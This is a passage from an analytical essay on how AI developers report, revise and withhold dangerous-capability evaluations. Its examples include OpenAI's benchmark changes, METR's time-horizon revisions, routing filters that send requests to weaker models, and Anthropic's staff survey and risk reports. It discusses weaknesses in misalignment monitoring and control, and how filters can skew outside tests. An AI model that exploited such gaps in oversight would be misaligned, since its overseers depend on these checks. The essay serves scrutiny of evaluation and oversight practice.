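The evidence for a deliberate attempt to flatter Astra is mixed. For a few hours Astra's hallucination rate was half the original figure, and Sol and Fable looked weaker at mathematics. But raising Sol's hacking score narrowed Astra's lead, and two Anthropic models' scores on a health test went up. The hallucination rates for Astra and Sol also fell together, by 2.2 and 2.8 points respectively, which looks more like a change to the test or its grader than a lucky run for one model. The change still made Astra look better relative to Sol, whose rate went from about three times Astra's to nearly five times, although the gap in percentage points shrank slightly.

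OpenAI explained that the 11.5% hacking score came from a reasoning level that customers cannot buy for Sol, so it was considering a return to 5.5%. The 5.5% figure is better for a customer choosing between products, but 11.5% may be better for a risk assessment, because OpenAI's own staff, or someone who stole the model, might be able to use the higher level. A developer that used the lower figure for one model and the higher figure for the next would overstate the rise between them, and a developer that did the reverse would hide a rise.

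A draft that OpenAI sent to journalists gave Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score as 98.6%, but the published page gave 99.9%. ARC Prize reports exactly these scores for Astra at maximum and high reasoning effort, respectively, using OpenAI's harness. OpenAI probably switched from reporting the score at maximum effort to reporting the best score across settings, since a disclaimer on the page describes evaluation scores as the highest at any effort. The difference is trivial here, but on a noisier test, taking the best of six settings could add several points by chance.

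All of these were launch benchmarks, published to show customers what Astra could do. OpenAI did not use them to decide whether the model had reached a threshold. It reports that assessment in a separate system card, whereas the changes Forlini found were to the launch page. The case shows how easily a company can revise scores without notice, but it is not evidence that OpenAI revised a finding about risk.

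### Testing one version and releasing another

The release of OpenAI's o1 in December 2024 came closer to a threshold decision. The o1 system card reported several scores below those of the earlier o1-preview, which puzzled readers because o1 seemed better in use. *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, by thezvi, includes an explanation that an OpenAI employee known as Roon gave on social media. Roon said that OpenAI had run its preparedness evaluations, which are meant to detect dangerous abilities, on an earlier checkpoint that followed instructions less well, and that the released model was better than o1-preview in every meaningful way.

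Roon added that these evaluations were meant to certify that models were not dangerous, not to show off their abilities, and that OpenAI now had to write such cards very often. But testing a weaker checkpoint is a poor way to certify safety, because a stronger version may reach a risk threshold that the tested one did not. The card rated o1 low risk for hacking and acting autonomously, and medium risk for persuasion and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

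thezvi doubted that o1 had really reached the high level in any category, and worried more that the same mistake could misclassify a later model. The account of what happened rests on one employee's posts. thezvi asked OpenAI which results applied to the released model and had received no substantive answer two days later. OpenAI could have prevented most of the confusion by naming the checkpoint beside each score, and could have fixed the underlying problem by repeating the most important tests on the final version.

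In 2025 reports accused Meta of the opposite error, boosting the scores of Llama 4 by testing an internal version that differed from the one it released. Meta denied this, but Forlini reports that Yann LeCun, its former chief AI scientist, later admitted that the company had "fudged" the results. Meta stood to gain from high scores because it was advertising a model. A developer trying to show that a model is safe gains from low scores, so a regulator should worry more about a tested version that is weaker than the released one.

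### Changes made openly

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems that OpenAI published in August 2024. Each problem comes from an open-source Python project, and a model solves it if its fix passes hidden tests. Developers adopted the benchmark widely, and OpenAI says it tracks this kind of ability as part of its Preparedness Framework. In the six months to February 2026, the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%, and OpenAI investigated whether the models or the test had reached a limit.

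OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a review of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and the review found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems. Some hidden tests required a detail that the problem never mentioned, such as a particular function name, and others checked for features outside the problem description. The faulty problems number about 82, or 16% of the whole benchmark, so a model that had never seen the answers would have struggled to score much above 84%.

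Some models had seen the answers. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models about the problems, and all three reproduced details of some original fixes or problem descriptions. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. In one case its written reasoning included information from the project's later release notes, which mentioned an option that the hidden tests required. Because faulty tests lower scores and leaked answers raise them, a change of a few points was no longer much evidence of a change in programming ability.

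OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro, where it found fewer and milder leaks. It gave good reasons, supported by examples that implicate its own model. But it did not include scores for the same models on both benchmarks, so readers can't tell from its account how to connect the old results to the new ones. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page labels the benchmark "Flawed" and notes a significant upgrade to Epoch's own harness in February 2026. Readers can see from this notice that they shouldn't compare scores from before and after the upgrade, but they would need scores for the same model on both versions of the harness to know how much to adjust.

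METR went further when it revised its time horizons in January 2026. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes two changes made together. METR expanded its task set from 170 to 228 tasks, adding 73, removing 15 and correcting 53. It also moved from its own testing software, Vivaria, to Inspect, a widely used system from UK AISI. METR ran three models on every combination of old and new tasks and software, so readers can separate the effects of the two changes. The horizons below are in minutes.

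| Model | Old tasks, old software | Old tasks, new software | New tasks, old software | New tasks, new software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | 6 | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | 56 | 57 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | 116 | 119 |

For o3, the new software took 16 minutes off the horizon on the old tasks but added 3 on the new ones, so most of o3's rise came from the change of tasks. METR also attributed the revisions overall mainly to the tasks and to random variation. The software had some effect, since GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better with Vivaria in paired comparisons on the old tasks. The estimates are also very uncertain, with a 95% interval of 49 to 171 minutes for o3 on the old tasks and software.

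The revision shortened the estimated doubling time for horizons since 2023 from 165 days to 131. Estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. If METR had applied the new method only to new models, readers would have mistaken part of GPT-5's gain for progress since GPT-4 and missed the errors in GPT-4's figures.

METR re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models. Some of the rest were no longer available, and others were too far from the frontier to affect the trend. It ran two models on the new tasks just before their developer withdrew them. A company assessing its own models has less excuse for missing re-estimates, because it can keep the old checkpoints.

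In March METR corrected a mistake in its statistics. It had fitted each model's success rate with the formula

p = 1/(1 + e^(−β(log h − log t)))

where t is the time a human needs for the task, h is the model's time horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. An unintended penalty on large values of β had made the curves too flat. This tended to lower the horizons of weak models and raise those of strong ones. Removing it cut recent models' horizons by up to 20% and changed earlier ones less. METR had applied the same method to every model, and the comparison between them was still wrong.

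METR records such corrections in a dated log on its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* page and publishes its data and code, which outsiders have used to test other assumptions. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. METR's trend is therefore more reliable than its estimate of any one model's horizon, and a threshold stated in hours would depend on that estimate.

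Saturation soon forced another revision. In May METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. It published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), in November. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR had added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, including designing AI evaluations for its own researchers to score. Human scoring is harder to keep consistent than automatic scoring, so future bridging runs may have to compare graders as well as models.

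## Results that outsiders cannot replicate

Readers usually learn about a developer's testing effort and changes of method from the developer itself, so they have to trust its account. Outsiders can check the result by re-running the test with the same model, materials and settings, or by replicating it, which means testing the same claim with their own set-up.

### What each check can find

Re-running a test can reveal a miscopied score, a lucky result or attempts that failed only because a server crashed, but not a fault in the test's design, because the re-run uses the same design. A replication can reveal design faults because independent testers rarely choose the same tasks, prompts and tools. The Google researchers who re-examined Meta's hacking tests in 2024 did both, and found the problem only when they replicated the tests with their own harness.

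A test can also mislead even when it is run correctly. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) describes such a case from OpenAI's report on its o3 model. The Virology Capabilities Test, made by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, measures how well models troubleshoot laboratory protocols. OpenAI used a version in which the model picks a single correct answer, and o3 scored 59%, the same as the earlier o1. SecureBio later tested both models with its recommended version, in which they had to identify every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% and o1 35%.

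Anyone with access to o1 and o3 could have repeated OpenAI's test and confirmed that both scored 59%, but readers would still have been wrong to infer that o3 was no better than o1 at this work. Reed and colleagues suggest that the easier format may have been saturated. OpenAI had also used an early draft of the test with slightly different questions, so the format may not explain the whole change. SecureBio published its recommended method only after the o3 report came out, so OpenAI had not ignored it.

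The two checks also differ in how closely the scores should agree. Suppose a model takes a test of 100 tasks. It always solves 15 of them, never solves 75, and solves each of the other 10 half the time, so its expected score is 20%. In a re-run, only those 10 tasks can come out differently, and the standard deviation of the score is

√(10 × 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 1.6 points

If outsiders instead write 100 new tasks of the same kind, the score also varies by chance with the choice of tasks, and its standard deviation rises to 4 points, the usual standard error for a 20% score on 100 tasks.

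Two runs would differ by six points or more only about 1% of the time on the same tasks, but about a third of the time on separate sets of tasks. A six-point gap in a re-run is therefore good evidence that something went wrong, while the same gap in a replication is little evidence of a problem. Close agreement in a re-run doesn't show whether the original tasks were a fair sample.

### Secret tasks and missing settings

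Outsiders can't re-run a test if they have never seen the questions. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4, for example, included a private test of 33 "Bioweapons knowledge questions" and described the subject as biological weapons and specific steps towards making them. Reed and colleagues point out that readers could not tell whether the questions required facts or planning, or how technical the answers had to be. Readers could have learned a good deal from one sample question with any dangerous details removed.

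Reed and colleagues reviewed the Opus 4 report and two others from spring 2025, for o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They checked each report's account of its chemical and biological tests against STREAM, a standard for what such reports should disclose. For most tests, two analysts independently judged whether the report met each criterion fully, partly or not at all. All three authors then settled disagreements and invited the companies to comment.

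Sixteen of the 23 criteria were met at least partly by one or more reports, but no report met the other seven. The missing items included sample questions, full details of elicitation, and the results that would have led the developer to a different conclusion. Individual tests met fewer criteria. The best-documented test in the Opus 4 report met 11 of 23 applicable criteria at least partly, and the best-documented one in the Gemini report met 5 of 19.

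These three reports were among the most detailed of their time, so the review probably makes the industry look better than it was. The review left out red teaming and trials of how much a model helps people, and STREAM did not exist when the companies wrote the reports. Some practice has since improved. In its 2026 assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1, for instance, Anthropic stated what result on each automated biology test it would treat as notable. In the three reports, Google gave confidence intervals for its virology scores but left out the human experts' results, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave the experts' results but left out the confidence intervals. A developer can hardly call a detail too sensitive to publish if a competitor has published it for a version of the same test.

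Missing settings are an even more common obstacle. For *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) built a database of about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. They checked whether each record contained the minimum information needed to repeat the test. For simple tests, this was the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks its words, and the maximum length of its output. For tests of agents, it also included the harness, the evaluation plan and the limits on the run.

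At least one of the basic reproducibility fields was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric. The plan and the limits were missing for every test of agents. Reuel and colleagues compared developers with outsiders in 180 cases where both had reported results for the same model on the same benchmark. On average, the developers' entries filled 0.0% of the basic reproducibility fields, and the outsiders' filled 16.6%.

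The zero describes the database, though, and may exaggerate how little developers disclose. Many records come from leaderboards or from evaluation software, which logs its settings automatically. A score copied from a launch page enters the database without its settings, even if the company published them in another document. Most of the benchmarks also have nothing to do with weapons or hacking. But 16.6% is poor too, and the minimum is lenient. It leaves out the hardware and the random seed, a number that fixes a program's random choices, so a record could meet the minimum and still not allow an exact re-run.

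Some conditions are hard to preserve even when the testers write everything down. For example, a model with live web search will find different pages next month. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) report in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* that Anthropic avoided this problem in one evaluation by having the model search a fixed collection of about 100,000 human-checked web documents.

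### Models that outsiders cannot test

Even with complete materials, outsiders need access to the model that was tested. Developers don't release their helpful-only checkpoints. Other checkpoints exist only for a few weeks before a launch. OpenAI reportedly tested an earlier checkpoint of o1 that customers never had. Developers also retire old models, which kept METR from updating some of its own time-horizon estimates.

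Filters make it hard to test even a model that anyone can buy. Some refuse flagged requests, and others send them to a weaker model. Last Week in AI (2026), a newsletter, reports that cybersecurity requests to Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released in September, go to the older Opus 4.8, and flagged biology requests go to Opus 5. An outsider who runs hacking tasks on Opus 5.5 may therefore be partly or wholly testing another model.

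If the filter diverts a share r of the tasks, the observed score is

observed score = (1 − r)s + rw

where s is the stronger model's score on the tasks it receives and w is the weaker model's score on the rest. If s is 60%, w is 20% and the filter diverts half the tasks, the outsider sees 40%. Against a threshold of 50%, the stronger model looks safe. This error favors the developer. Outsiders who doubt a "below the threshold" finding will get a score that is too low, and may appear to confirm the finding they set out to challenge.

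Labeling each answer with the model that produced it would help only a little. The tester could discard the tasks that were diverted to another model, but the filter targets the most dangerous requests, so the remaining tasks would matter least for a risk assessment.

Researchers have objected to these restrictions. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies AI evaluation, complained in June 2026 about the filters on Claude Fable 5, a general-release model. *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* (Dent, 2026) reported on 11 June that the company had since made concessions to researchers. In August, Anthropic also cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms, according to *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026).

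The August change helped ordinary biologists more than people trying to check a risk assessment. Constantin reports that Anthropic still barred work with both peaceful and harmful uses, such as virology and toxicology, and a test of biological risk consists largely of such work. The change also complicated replication, because someone who tested Fable 5 in July would have met different filters from someone who tested it in September. Outsiders therefore need to record the date of a test as well as the model.

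The filters are reasonable, because a filter that let through anyone who claimed to be a researcher would stop few attackers. But a developer that filters its public model can't treat the lack of contrary results from outsiders as support for its own assessment.

### What happened when outsiders checked

Outsiders have often confirmed developers' scores on tests they could run themselves. Epoch AI ran GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions, on many models and found that most of the scores developers had reported were close to its own. This is good evidence that companies do not routinely invent or inflate results. But GPQA results are easy to replicate, because the questions are public, each has one correct answer, and the model needs no tools or elaborate harness.

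In December 2024 OpenAI announced that o3 had scored over 25% on FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of mostly unpublished mathematics problems. Other models scored under 2% at the time. Epoch AI tested the released o3 in April 2025 and got about 10%.

Epoch AI suggested that OpenAI might have used a stronger harness, allowed more computing time or tested on a different selection of problems. OpenAI's figure probably came from a version of the benchmark with 180 problems, while Epoch AI used a later version with 290. ARC Prize, which had tested o3 in December, said the released model was different from the one it had tested, and was tuned for use in products and run with less computing power.

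The choice of problems can't account for the whole gap. A score of 25% on 180 problems means 45 correct answers. If the later set contained all 180 and o3 had failed all 110 additions, it would still have scored 45 out of 290, or about 16%. The rest must come mainly from the model, the harness and the computing time. Nobody outside OpenAI could separate their effects, because that would have required re-running the test with the December model and settings.

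OpenAI had not necessarily misreported anything. It said in December that the high score depended on a lot of computing time, and its results also included a lower bound close to Epoch AI's later figure. As with the two hacking scores for GPT-5.6 Sol, the lower figure was more useful for customers and the higher one for a risk assessment.

Reuel and colleagues' database suggests that different organisations often disagree when they report the same measurement. They found 181 such groups of results, and in 94 of them (52%) the scores differed by more than their 5% threshold. Among all pairs of model and benchmark with more than one reporter, the share was 7.2%. The 52% figure comes from closer comparisons, but the threshold ignores sampling error, so some of the 94 differences may be due to chance.

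Such comparisons are also rare, since 98.2% of the pairs had a result from only one party. Developers were seldom the only source of results on safety benchmarks, but they were more often the only source for tests of agents. The harness and budget can change scores the most in agent tests, so Epoch AI's reassuring findings on GPQA are a poor guide to those tests.

### Evidence that only a reviewer saw

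Some risk assessments rest on evidence other than test scores, such as examples of how a model behaved inside the company. Outsiders can't re-run these incidents and can only read the evidence, which the developer may redact.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes a long argument about misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic judged the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment to be low as of July. It argues in part that it would probably catch or limit harmful behavior by its models, and an appendix describes how the company monitors its own staff's use of them.

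METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) read the internal version. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, they agreed with the conclusion as a best guess, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They thought the report fell far short of ruling out misalignment with confidence, and they doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

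Examples missing from the public version led Jurkovic and colleagues to think the monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers of the public report would therefore have been too optimistic about one of the safeguards in the argument, however closely they read it. They might still have reached the same overall conclusion, since METR did, but for a reason that will stop applying as models improve.

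METR checked the reasoning but did not re-run or replicate any results. Its reviewers worked only from the internal report and called their work relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but it removed nothing, and its feedback led to minor changes that didn't affect the conclusions. Readers therefore learned that the hidden examples were unfavorable, though they still can't judge the examples for themselves.

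Reviewers can make redactions less misleading by stating how much the hidden material mattered. METR (2026) listed public and nonpublic evidence separately when it reviewed an earlier Anthropic report, on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that nothing withheld was important to its conclusions except where noted. METR could not give that assurance in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), where Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

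### How much secrecy is justified

Developers have three main reasons to withhold testing materials: the materials could help an attacker, the answers could leak into training data, and competitors could learn from the materials. Each reason is much stronger for some materials than for others.

The risk of misuse justifies withholding weapons questions, expert answers and the prompts that got past a model's refusals, but not basic facts such as the number of questions or attempts.

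The risk of leaks justifies keeping most questions private, though a developer can still publish one example. But withholding questions from the public does not always keep them from the company whose models are being tested. OpenAI, for example, had commissioned FrontierMath and had access to most of its problems. Outsiders have little means of checking for leaks. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite a 2025 index of developers' transparency, which found that no major developer adequately disclosed the overlap between its training data and its tests.

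Protecting trade secrets is the hardest reason for withholding information for an outsider to assess, because only the company knows what a competitor would gain. Anthropic gave this kind of reason for its redactions to METR's October assessment, saying the information could speed up other AI developers. That could be a safety concern as well as a commercial one, but Anthropic benefits from the redactions in either case.

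Vishwarupe and colleagues propose a way to respect these reasons without accepting every claim on trust. Under their proposal, NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, would require anyone submitting a paper to list its safety claims and assign each to a tier of disclosure.

| Tier | When it applies | What the authors must provide | What the claim can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Publication adds no material risk | Prompts, code, scoring rules, model version and instructions for a re-run | Ordinary scientific conclusions |
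| Controlled | Publication is risky, but confidential review is possible | Private access for qualified reviewers, and a public summary with reasons for the redactions | Strong but qualified conclusions |
| Restricted | Even confidential review is not possible | The claim, and the reasons why nobody can review the evidence | Background only |

Under the restricted tier, developers could keep evidence secret, but authors could not use that evidence to claim that a model was below a threshold or that its safeguards were adequate. Vishwarupe and colleagues expect the objection that this would drive companies away from the conference. They reply that if a company can't show its evidence even to a confidential panel, readers have learned something about the claim.

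The proposal is less clear about which claims belong in the restricted tier. Its example for that tier is a live test of whether a model helps people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. But the paper sends claims about such weapons to a confidential panel of five to seven people, and its sample submission places a weapons test with 2,400 prompts in the controlled tier. The panel would include staff of government AI safety institutes, who could work at secure sites. If those institutes can handle the material, few claims should need the restricted tier.

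Capacity is a more serious problem. The trial would cover at most five papers per conference cycle. Few people are qualified to review such claims, and some of them have worked with the companies involved. Vishwarupe and colleagues would exclude anyone who had collaborated with the authors in the past five years, which makes the panel more independent but harder to fill. They present the scheme as a standard for scientific papers, not as a system regulators could adopt unchanged.

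Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, argues for more openness than a confidential panel would provide. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) gives three reasons to publish as much as possible of the evidence behind outside investigations. Companies learn about each other's safety methods mainly from public documents, because private exchanges between competitors are legally and socially awkward. Scientists outside the industry need the evidence to help set standards, and they have less to gain from rapid development. Publication also lets people judge the evaluators, which makes it harder for a company to hire a friendly one.

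The last reason directly challenges the controlled tier. A panel that publishes only a verdict asks the public to trust the panel instead of the developer. Vishwarupe and colleagues propose limiting this problem with fixed terms, records of who saw what, and published reasons for each choice of tier. These measures would make a biased panel less likely, but readers still could not tell a careful review from a careless one. Cotra makes the related point in *Science and speculation* (2026) that norms such as reproducibility are easier to verify than personal virtue.

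Cotra accepts that full openness is impossible. METR published a methodology with its report on an incident at the AI platform Hugging Face, but not its prompts or code, and Cotra expects limited staff time and redactions to constrain other investigations too. Cotra also writes specifically about the risk that people lose control of AI systems, where most of the evidence concerns model behavior and safeguard quality. The case for openness is weaker in biology, where the evidence may include working instructions.

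The two positions are compatible if developers decide what to disclose item by item instead of for the whole assessment. A developer can give working weapons protocols to a confidential panel and publish the token budget, scoring rule, model version and number of attempts in the system card. A developer that restricts the entire assessment to the panel because some questions are dangerous withholds much more than it needs to.

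Cotra adds that companies' claims about loss of control are often too general for anyone to verify or disprove, a problem that no tier of disclosure can solve. Replication requires a claim that could turn out to be false, such as "the model solves fewer than 25% of these tasks within 50 million tokens". The STREAM review found the same weakness in the biology reports of 2025, none of which specified what results would have made the developer abandon its conclusion. Outsiders who ran their own tests could have got a different score without knowing whether it contradicted the company's conclusion.

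## Staff judgement in place of tests in Anthropic's assessments of automated AI research

Anthropic has relied mainly on the opinions of its own staff to assess one of its most important risks, that a model could automate AI research or greatly speed it up. These opinions are harder for outsiders to check than any test. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic wrote that models able to do research on their own could advance a technical field fast enough to upset the balance of power within and between countries. If such models also had dangerous goals, they could cause catastrophes themselves. Anthropic concentrated on AI research partly because faster progress there could bring on other AI risks, and partly because its staff understand that field best.

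### Why Anthropic turned to a survey

By February, Claude Opus 4.6 had saturated most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work, so Anthropic needed other evidence if it wanted to say that the model could not automate research. The high scores did not prove that it could, because a model that completes well-defined programming tasks may still be unable to run a research project.

Anthropic surveyed 16 staff members and based its finding mainly on their answers. The most important question was whether Claude Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher at Anthropic within three months, given modest improvements to its tools and harness. Anthropic reported that "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined". It concluded that the model could not fully automate research and was not very close to doing so, and it rated the risk of catastrophe "very low".

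In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May 2026, METR agreed with the rating but thought the survey gave little support for it. Its most serious objection to the survey's design was that the lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Someone who put the chance of the model reaching the threshold at 1% had to choose the same answer as someone who put it at 45%. If all 16 people had put it at 40%, Anthropic could have reported that they unanimously answered "Unlikely". METR recommended adding an answer such as "below 1%", or letting people write any percentage.

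Five of the 16 respondents did not at first choose the lowest answer, which ruled the ability out. Anthropic followed up with them in direct messages and reported that they had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It followed up only with people whose answers implied higher risk, although some of the other eleven may have misread the question in the opposite direction. Such selective checking can bias the result, as can looking for bugs only after an unwelcome score. METR saw summaries of the conversations, found no sign of strong pressure and called the problem minor. Even so, the follow-ups changed a split result into one that Anthropic described as unanimous.

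One of the five never answered the question directly. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different", and counted the missing answer as a no. METR more accurately reported that fifteen people put the chance below 50% after the follow-ups and one did not answer.

The survey's wording may also have encouraged low answers. Anthropic named ASL-4, a level in its safety policy, in the survey's title and told staff in the first line that their answers were a main input to ruling that level "out or in". METR did not object to mentioning the purpose, but thought the title and first line could plausibly have made staff somewhat more likely to give answers that ruled the level out. It thought the heading of the table containing the key question might have had a similar effect, because the heading referred to abilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three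 months. Anthropic also left out the word "modest" when it described the improvements to the model's harness in the risk report. This made the result look slightly stronger, because staff who doubted that small improvements would be enough had not been asked about large ones.

Even with a better questionnaire, staff might not have been able to judge such things accurately. METR's randomised trials of how AI affects programmers' productivity had made it doubt that people accurately estimate the effect on their own work. It especially doubted that people who had spent little time with a model could estimate the most it might do with good elicitation. The respondents' everyday use of Opus 4.6 was itself a kind of elicitation, and METR asked Anthropic to report in future what access respondents had and for how long. Without that information, a "no" from someone who had tried the model for an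 afternoon counts the same as one from someone who had spent a month building tools around it.

METR treated the small sample as a minor problem. That seems right, because a survey of 160 people would have measured staff opinion more precisely but would not have shown whether the opinion was correct.

Anthropic's argument also had two gaps that no survey could fill. It treated AI research as an early proxy for research in other dangerous fields without arguing that automation would reach AI research first. It also assumed that the danger required full automation. METR pointed out that if models did all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people chose the research direction, progress could still speed up enormously.

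### Why METR still agreed

METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the "very low" rating if it had seen only Anthropic's published evidence. It agreed because its own tests suggested that Opus 4.6 could not do such research, and because the public had used the model for months without any credible report of it automating a risky field. Jurkovic and colleagues later similarly accepted the conclusion of Anthropic's misalignment argument for reasons other than the company's.

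Some of this outside evidence appeared only after Anthropic had released the model. A regulator deciding in February whether to rely on the assessment would have had the survey but not the evidence from months of public use. METR began its official review on 6 March and sent Anthropic its finished versions on 27 April. By then Anthropic had a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, which the review did not cover.

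A careful reader could have used public documents to find some of the faults, but not those in how Anthropic asked its question and counted the answers.

| METR's finding | Where the evidence was |
|---|---|
| Five people first gave a different answer | Public, in the Opus 4.6 system card |
| The argument ignored large speed-ups short of full automation | Public, in the risk report |
| Anthropic gave no argument for using AI research as a proxy | Public, in the risk report |
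| The wording of the survey leaned towards low answers | Nonpublic list of questions |
| The risk report left out the word "modest" | Nonpublic list of questions |
| One person never answered the key question | Correspondence with Anthropic |
| The follow-ups showed no sign of strong pressure | Nonpublic summaries |

METR also relied on the nonpublic list of questions for its analysis of the 50% cut-off. Other private material helped Anthropic's case, including examples of Opus 4.6's mistakes and the results of internal monitoring for faster progress. METR considered this meaningful evidence of lower risk, though not enough without the outside evidence. Anthropic might have persuaded more readers by publishing some of the private material.

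Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing much of what is known about the survey. It disclosed the five initial answers, gave METR the questions and told METR about the missing answer. It could have vetoed METR's review but made no redactions. METR published two versions of the review. The first addressed the risk report as it stood, and the second took account of corrections METR expected Anthropic to make, including to the survey count. METR advised readers to use the first version, which records the original mistake.

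### A new threshold and two versions of one report

Anthropic's July 2026 policy measures the danger by the pace of progress, whereas the company had earlier compared the model with an entry-level employee. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the policy's threshold is met if two conditions hold. Anthropic observes or expects overall progress in capabilities at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to the research, and it is plausible that the increase comes from AI automating the research rather than from more computing power or other inputs.

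The new definition addresses METR's objection about full automation, because models could double the pace of progress while people still chose the direction. It also requires new judgements, since someone must choose a measure of progress, pick the earlier period for comparison and decide what caused the increase. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, found the new wording harder to parse but acceptable. Mowshowitz also expects developers to rewrite a threshold, or find a way round it, if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless.

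Whether a new model looks like steady progress or a jump can depend on the measure. Mowshowitz compares two results from Anthropic's August report for Model 2, an unreleased system. On AECI, Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks into one scale, Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead, or about a month of progress. On a test of how well models could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, it scored 62.8%, against 50.3% for Claude Mythos 5 and 54.8% for Mythos Preview. Mowshowitz guesses that AECI understates Model 2 because Anthropic built the model for internal work and did not give it a broad range of skills.

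Anthropic's August report, published on the 14th, covered its models as of 15 July. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reported that day that the company said AI was making its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the speed had doubled. SiliconANGLE reported that Anthropic was less confident than before that it was below the threshold. The public therefore had some warning that the finding was uncertain, but did not know how close to the threshold Anthropic thought it was.

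METR read a private version in which, according to Brinsa (2026) in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Brinsa reports that METR used figures from the private version to calculate that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

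The public statement accurately summarized Anthropic's best guess. But a reader of "not yet by a factor of 2" could reasonably have assumed 1.3 or 1.5, and would probably have reacted differently to 1.97. No measurement of research progress is precise enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2, so the figure gave little reason to treat the models as below the threshold. Anthropic could have published the sentence about exceeding two without revealing anything about its methods.

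METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026) that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, and also thought it plausible that they had already crossed what it calls Anthropic's early warning threshold. These findings are compatible because an early warning should come before the danger. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the investigation and did not see the unredacted report, went further, arguing that Anthropic had already crossed that threshold.

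| Date in 2026 | Source | Had AI doubled the pace of progress? |
|---|---|---|
| 14 August | Anthropic's public risk report | Not yet |
| August | The private version, as Brinsa reports it | Probably just short of it, but plausibly yes |
| Early November | Anthropic's filing for its share sale, as Cotra quotes it | It "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 5 November | METR | Plausibly yes, by mid-July |
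| 6 November | Cotra | Yes |

Part of the disagreement may come from what each party compared. Anthropic's public statement compared its research with how fast the same work would go without AI. The threshold compares progress with an earlier period, and a company can speed up for other reasons too, such as hiring. Suppose progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, which is about METR's best guess for October. AI alone has then raised the pace to

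1 + 0.8 × (2 − 1) = 1.8 times

the old rate. On those numbers Anthropic could correctly say that AI had not doubled its speed, and Cotra could correctly say that the company had crossed the threshold, since the second condition requires only that AI is a plausible cause of the increase.

### METR's investigation of the speed-up

The estimate of 80% comes from a second METR assessment, published the same day as the review. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks on the assessment, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. Anthropic supplied free tokens but paid no fee. METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models, so it had to accept Anthropic's scores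 for them.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised by a speed-up of about 1.3 or 3 times. The public part of the case relies on AECI, and METR's results depended heavily on how it analysed the index.

| Analysis | Speed-up since October 2025 |
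|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times |
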